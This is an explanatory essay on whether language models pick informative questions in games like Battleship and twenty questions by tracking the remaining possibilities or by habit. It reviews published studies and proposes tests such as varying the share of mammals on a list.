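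| Question | Ordinary EIG | EIG for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the first board? | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Is it the second board? | 0.97 bits | 0.17 bits |

The second question provides more information, but most of it concerns a difference that doesn't matter for the goal. Only the first question is certain to settle whether any ships touch.

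## Optimal design or familiar kinds of question

A language model can score high on expected information gain (EIG) in two ways. It may be tracking the possibilities, so that as their probabilities change, its choice shifts towards the question that now has the highest EIG. Or it may be asking, regardless of the current probabilities, kinds of question that are common in human text and usually split the possibilities well.

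A model learns everything it does from data, including any ability to divide a list in half, so a model using a learned skill can still be tracking the possibilities. It is tracking them if the current probabilities affect which question it chooses. A researcher can test this by changing the list of animals so that the model's usual question becomes a poor one, then checking whether the model switches to a better question or keeps asking the old one out of habit.

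### Why the average score can't settle it

Suppose a model opens every game with "Is it a mammal?" regardless of which animals are on the list. On three lists of 16 animals, with eight, six and five mammals, the question has an expected information gain of 1, 0.95 and 0.90 bits. The average is 0.95 bits, while a perfect player would average 1. A few wrong labels could hide a difference that small.

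The same thing happens with the 100 animals that Choudhury and colleagues used as targets in their experiments, which Hartmann and colleagues reprint. Of these, 59 are mammals, so if all 100 are equally likely, "Is it a mammal?" yields an expected 0.98 bits. The asker never sees the list, so a model that always opens with this question because it is the most familiar one in the game gets the same nearly perfect score as a model that chooses it after considering every animal it can think of.

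Low scores are ambiguous too. In the fox game from *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, Llama 2 learned that the target was not a bird and then asked whether it was a mammal. The question had zero expected information gain because only mammals remained. The model may have asked it out of habit, or it may have lost track of the first answer and chosen a good question for the candidates it thought were left. If four birds and four mammals had still been possible, the question would have had an expected gain of one bit.

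Better evidence comes from watching what happens to a model's questions when the situation changes.

### The kinds of question GPT-4 asked

In their 2024 Battleship study, Grand and colleagues sorted questions by answer type. People mostly asked for a yes/no or a number, and sometimes for a colour, direction or location. Without examples, GPT-4 asked only yes/no questions that resemble moves in ordinary Battleship, such as "Is there a ship at 2-C?"

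This looks like habit. In ordinary Battleship, players name tiles, and presumably most writing about the game describes them doing so. The instructions allowed any question with a one-word answer, and on most of the boards a question about a ship's length would have had a higher expected information gain.

An even simpler possibility is that GPT-4 copied the tile from its instructions, which explain the coordinates using 2-C, the tile in row 2, column C. The paper prints only this one example, so it isn't clear how often that happened.

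When the prompt included 30 questions from people, both GPT-4 and CodeLlama produced roughly the same mix of question types as people, and CodeLlama came closer. The examples could explain this. Nearly half of the questions in the human data are about the length of a ship, so 30 random examples would include about 14 of them. A model could match people by continuing the list in the same proportions, without using the board.

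For each of the 18 boards, the paper also prints one randomly chosen question from GPT-4 and one from people. Sixteen of GPT-4's questions and eight of people's ask how many tiles a ship has. However, GPT-4's questions had already been selected as the best of ten, which favours questions about length over yes/no questions.

### What changed when GPT-4 couldn't see the board

Hiding the board is a more direct test, because a player asking questions purely from habit would do equally well without seeing it. With the board hidden, GPT-4's average expected information gain fell when it was given examples and hardly changed when it wasn't, but these averages don't show changes in the share of redundant questions. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's figures, assuming its averages cover only the questions that were turned into working programs.

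| GPT-4's prompt | Average EIG | Redundant questions | Average EIG of the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and board | 0.77 bits | 33% | 1.15 bits |
| Examples, no board | 0.60 bits | 37% | 0.95 bits |
| Board, no examples | 0.66 bits | 13% | 0.75 bits |
| No board, no examples | 0.65 bits | 28% | 0.90 bits |

When GPT-4 was given examples, showing it the board barely reduced the share of redundant questions. It seems to have done little to check whether the answer to its question was already visible on the board. But the non-redundant questions were more informative when it saw the board, so the board had some effect on which questions it asked.

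Without examples, the two averages are almost identical because showing GPT-4 the board had two effects that cancelled out. It cut the share of redundant questions by more than half, but it made the other questions less informative. The questions were also shorter with the board, averaging 5.2 words compared with 6.6 without it. GPT-4 may have asked about single hidden tiles when it could see which tiles were hidden, and asked broader questions when it couldn't. This is uncertain because only 40 percent of the questions in the third row became working programs, compared with 69 percent in the fourth.

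So GPT-4 used the board to some extent. Rothe and colleagues checked this in people by randomly reassigning their questions to boards. The same check would work on any model that has been given the 18 boards, and it would require no new data.

### Redundant questions and GPT-5

A player who asks stock questions without checking the board will often ask about something already visible. GPT-5 asked only roughly one redundant question in 54 games of Collaborative Battleship, which suggests that it checks the board.

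The same measure is much weaker evidence in other games. Llama 4 Scout asked many redundant questions in Battleship but almost none in Guess Who?, and more careful reasoning is very unlikely to explain the difference. In Guess Who?, Grand and colleagues told the models to ask something different from their earlier questions. Each character has 17 traits, such as hair colour and nose shape, and the player asks only eight questions. A player who asks about an unused trait each time will almost always avoid redundancy, even without knowing which characters are left.

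Avoiding redundant questions is easier than choosing good ones, because it only requires noticing that the answer is already known. GPT-5's average of 89 percent of the maximum is therefore more impressive than avoiding redundancy, and a set of stock questions is very unlikely to have produced it on boards that change with every shot.

The wording of GPT-5's questions supports the same conclusion. In one game it asked, "Is the length-5 ship on row D?" In another, where a program chose the shots, it asked whether at least one remaining length-2 ship lay entirely within the first four columns. These questions depend on which ships are still afloat, and GPT-5 is unlikely to have copied them whole from human text. But the prompt lists the unsunk ships and their lengths, so the model could have added these details to a familiar question such as "Is the ship in row D?"

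A question can closely fit the state of the game and still split the remaining boards badly. The question about the ships of length two, for example, yielded just 0.18 of a possible 0.531 bits.

### A map of the questions

Grand and colleagues also compared the language of human and model questions in Collaborative Battleship. They used an embedding model to turn each question into a long list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings got similar numbers. They then reduced each list to two numbers and plotted each question as a point. They report that people and models "occupy overlapping but systematically distinct regions".

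This is some evidence that the models were not simply reproducing the questions these players asked, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the models relied on habit. People typed questions like "Is orange vert?", while GPT-4o wrote "Does row F contain any part of a ship?" This difference in style alone could separate their questions on the map, even if both relied on the same few kinds of question. Models may also have habits that these 42 people don't share.

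The map also leaves out the state of the board. "Is there a ship in row A?" would sit at the same point in every game, although its expected information gain may be half a bit in one and zero in another. The map was drawn with t-SNE, which keeps neighbours together better than it preserves the distances between groups, so the gaps don't measure how different the questions are. To learn about tracking, one would have to compare the questions that people and models ask from the same position, and then see how both sets of questions change in the next position.

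### Training a model to ask informative questions

If a model's questions come from habit, training it on EIG should change them. Hartmann and colleagues trained Alibaba's 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on games of twenty questions about 1,000 things in 20 categories, such as fruit, rivers and musical instruments. They then tested the models on animals and plants, which were not among the training categories.

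The researchers trained the models with two rewards. One encouraged winning quickly, giving 5 points for naming the target and subtracting 1 point for any other question. The other was the question's EIG, calculated from the model's own beliefs. For the first half of training, the researchers used only the reward for winning, because the models rarely made a specific guess.

| Model | Animals, before | Animals, after | Plants, before | Plants, after |
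|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 7.6% | 21.0% | 6.8% | 16.6% |
| 14 billion parameters | 35.0% | 39.2% | 11.8% | 13.6% |

After training, the smaller model asked more hypothesis-scanning questions, which name a candidate, and began asking them earlier in the game. The larger model's share of these questions hardly changed. Early in a game, naming a candidate usually has a lower EIG than asking about a shared property. The smaller model's shift probably came from the reward for winning, but Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the effects of the two rewards to future work. They report how often the models won and guessed, but not the EIG of the questions.

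They also print two pairs of example games. In one of these, the target is a honey bee. Before training, the larger model opens by asking whether the animal is domesticated. From the seventh question on, it asks about deer, pigs, sheep, rodents, horses, elephants, camels and other mammals until it runs out of turns, but it never asks whether the animal is a mammal. It asks about wild pigs seven questions after learning that the animal is not related to pigs.

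After training, the model opens with "Is the animal a mammal?" and finds the honey bee in eleven questions. The answers show in turn that the animal is cold-blooded, has wings and can fly, and the model then asks whether it is a bird. That question is redundant because birds are warm-blooded. But it is a natural question about a flying animal, and a player following a familiar sequence would ask it.

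The trained model moved towards the most familiar opening question in the game. That question has an EIG of 0.98 bits on this list, so training on EIG would encourage it, but so would imitating people. We can't tell from the example which happened. The researchers also picked these games to illustrate an improvement, so they may not be typical.

### The mammal test

To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs situations where the familiar question is a bad one. The simplest way to create them is to change the number of mammals on a list of 16 equally likely animals.

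| Mammals on the list | EIG of "Is it a mammal?" |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1 bit |
| 12 | 0.81 bits |
| 14 | 0.54 bits |
| 15 | 0.34 bits |
| 16 | 0 bits |

With 15 mammals, the question only tests for the one animal that isn't a mammal. A model that still asks it is following habit, provided that a better question is easy to find. The researcher could ensure this by choosing animals so that exactly half of every list lives in Africa, which makes "Does it live in Africa?" always worth 1 bit. A model that is tracking the possibilities should ask about mammals less and less often down the table, while one acting from habit should ask about them equally often in every row.

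*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* comes fairly close to this test. Six models played with sets of 4 to 1,024 subjects and were told to ask questions that divide the remaining candidates evenly. Two of the models got a "yes" to 49 percent of their opening questions, while the lowest got one to 22 percent. All six played the same 68 games with the same targets, so luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Some answerers also said "no" by mistake, but even the least reliable was right about 90 percent of the time.

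The opening questions split the subjects as unevenly when there were eight as when there were 1,024, so the models' difficulty was not in reading a long text. The paper concludes that the models have "a prior over what makes a good question", which amounts to a habit. The models that got a "yes" 49 percent of the time haven't necessarily passed the test, since a player who asks narrow questions in half of the games and broad ones in the other half would also get a "yes" about half the time.

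The same games contain evidence of flexibility. Two models sometimes asked about the article's title, for example whether it began with a letter from A to M, although nothing in the instructions suggested this. They did so in about a quarter of their questions on larger sets, and no model did it with fewer than 32 subjects. These were also the only two models that gained a full bit per question. Splitting the alphabet isn't a usual way to play twenty questions, but it becomes useful when there are too many subjects to sort neatly by meaning. Splitting an ordered list in half is a familiar idea in programming, but the models used it only on large sets.

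### Harder versions of the test

A model could pass the mammal test with a slightly more detailed habit. Many people who saw a list full of mammals would ask about size instead, and a model could have learned to do the same without estimating any probabilities.

Unequal priors make this harder. For example, a model could be given a list of eight mammals and eight other animals and told that a lottery will choose the target, with 15 tickets for each mammal and one for each other animal. Mammals then have 120 of the 128 tickets, so "Is it a mammal?" yields an expected 0.34 bits, the same as on the list with 15 mammals. If four of the mammals and four of the others live in Africa, asking whether the target lives there yields 1 bit. A model that only counts animals will rate the two questions equally, because each splits the list in half. By contrast, even five-year-olds adjusted to unequal probabilities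 in the Max Planck group's experiments.

A third version would use 16 invented creatures and a table of their properties, with made-up words for both. No question about these creatures would be common in human text, so the model would have to work out from the table which properties divide them well. If its average EIG stayed as high as it is with real animals, memory for particular questions could not explain the high average.

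Filbry and colleagues did something similar with invented proteins, but they tested how models update their beliefs and did not let them choose the questions. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* includes logic problems in which the model has to ask for missing facts one at a time, and stock questions from a parlour game don't help. The models could solve these problems when they had all the facts, but were poor at working out which ones they needed. When two facts were missing, the models underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling them the right number helped only slightly. These results suggest that skill at twenty questions may not carry over to unfamiliar material, although the study doesn't compare performance on the same problem with familiar and unfamiliar content.

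### Measuring both at once

A model may be partly tracking and partly following habit, and a regression can estimate how much each contributes. For any two questions x and y that the model might ask,

ln [P(x) / P(y)] = α × [EIG(x) − EIG(y)] + β × [ln f(x) − ln f(y)]

Here P is the probability that the model asks the question, and f is how common the question is in human text. A model that only tracks the possibilities has a positive α and a β of zero, while one that chooses questions only by how common they are has an α of zero and a positive β.

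In a made-up example, a model asks about mammals in 80 percent of games when the list has eight of them and in 60 percent when it has 15. In all other games it asks about Africa. On the first list both questions have an EIG of 1 bit, so the odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the mammal question are due to familiarity alone. On the second list, the mammal question's EIG is 0.66 bits lower and the odds fall to 1.5 to 1, which gives an α of about 1.5 per bit. The model therefore responds to the probabilities, but it would take a difference of 0.94 bits, nearly the largest possible, to offset its preference for the familiar question.

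The estimate is possible only because the lists make familiar questions good in some games and bad in others. If familiar questions were always good, EIG and frequency would rise and fall together, and a regression could not separate their effects.

Frequency is also hard to measure, since the companies that make the leading models don't publish their training data. A substitute is to ask the model many times for an opening question, without giving it a list, and count how often it asks each question. GPT-4's questions without a board are a record of this kind. Rothe and colleagues' log-linear model of human questions has a similar form, but uses a question's complexity instead of its frequency.

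### Habit in people

People also reuse question templates they have recently seen, so following habit doesn't set models apart from them. How people do this suggests that habit and tracking can work together. When people in Liquin and Gureckis's experiment reused a template, 19 percent of their questions exactly matched the version a program would have picked as most informative. The program's choices explained 38 percent of the variation in the EIG of reused questions. Liquin and Gureckis think that past experience may determine which questions come to mind, and that people choose among those at least partly by how informative they are now.

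Language models that reason in writing could work in the same way. Qwen3, for instance, considered several questions per turn in the game with forty cities. If the candidates come from habit and the choice among them depends on the current list, both explanations are partly right. But a good method of choosing doesn't help if the best kind of question never becomes a candidate, and Llama 3.3 hardly ever asked open questions in the game that Hutson and colleagues ran.

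Liquin and Gureckis's boards, each of which favours one set of templates over the other, would make a good test for models. A model could read one set of templates and then write questions for all ten boards, as people did.

### Habit as a cheap approximation

Calculating EIG takes a lot of work, and a good habit gets most of the benefit with almost no effort. Someone who always opens with "Is it a mammal?" gives up only 0.02 bits on the list of 100 animals. It may be quite rational for a player with limited time to rely on questions that have worked before and to think harder only when those questions stop working.

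For *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) wrote a program that tracks how likely each possibility is and always asks the question with the highest EIG. They then trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to copy it. In a game with 40 possible words, training cut the model's average number of guesses from 32 to 3.4, compared with 2.3 for the program. This version of the model also learned to list the words that were still possible before each guess.

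In a second task, the model had to work out three hidden logic circuits by testing them. It solved none before training and 92 percent afterwards, even when it had learned only from the program's questions and answers and not from the program's beliefs. In tasks where the final answer required more inference, models trained this way gathered plenty of information but failed to use it to make the right decision, so a model can apparently ask good questions without having beliefs it can use for anything else.

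But when Li and colleagues left one of the three tasks out of the training and tested the model on it, neither its way of asking questions nor its preference for informative ones carried over much. Anyone who saw only the model's scores on the trained tasks would think it was an optimal experimenter. Testing on a new task is therefore useful, and it matters in practice because an approximation that works for one kind of problem can fail without warning on another.

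### What choices can't reveal

A model that passed all of these tests still might not be calculating EIG. When every question gets a clear and truthful yes or no, a model that looks for an even split will always choose the same questions as one that computes entropies.

Other kinds of question can distinguish between these two. When some questions have more than two possible answers, or when answers are partly random, the question with the most even split may not be the most informative. For example, Choudhury and colleagues' question about heavy metal would attract a player looking for an even split, although it yields almost no information.

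Beyond that, researchers would have to look inside the model. Grand and colleagues base their suggestion that GPT-5 may already use effective strategies of its own only on how well it plays. Stronger evidence would come from finding an estimate of the chance of a "yes" in a model's internal activity and showing that changing this estimate changes the question the model asks. Outside researchers have the access this requires for open models such as Qwen and Llama, but not for GPT-5.
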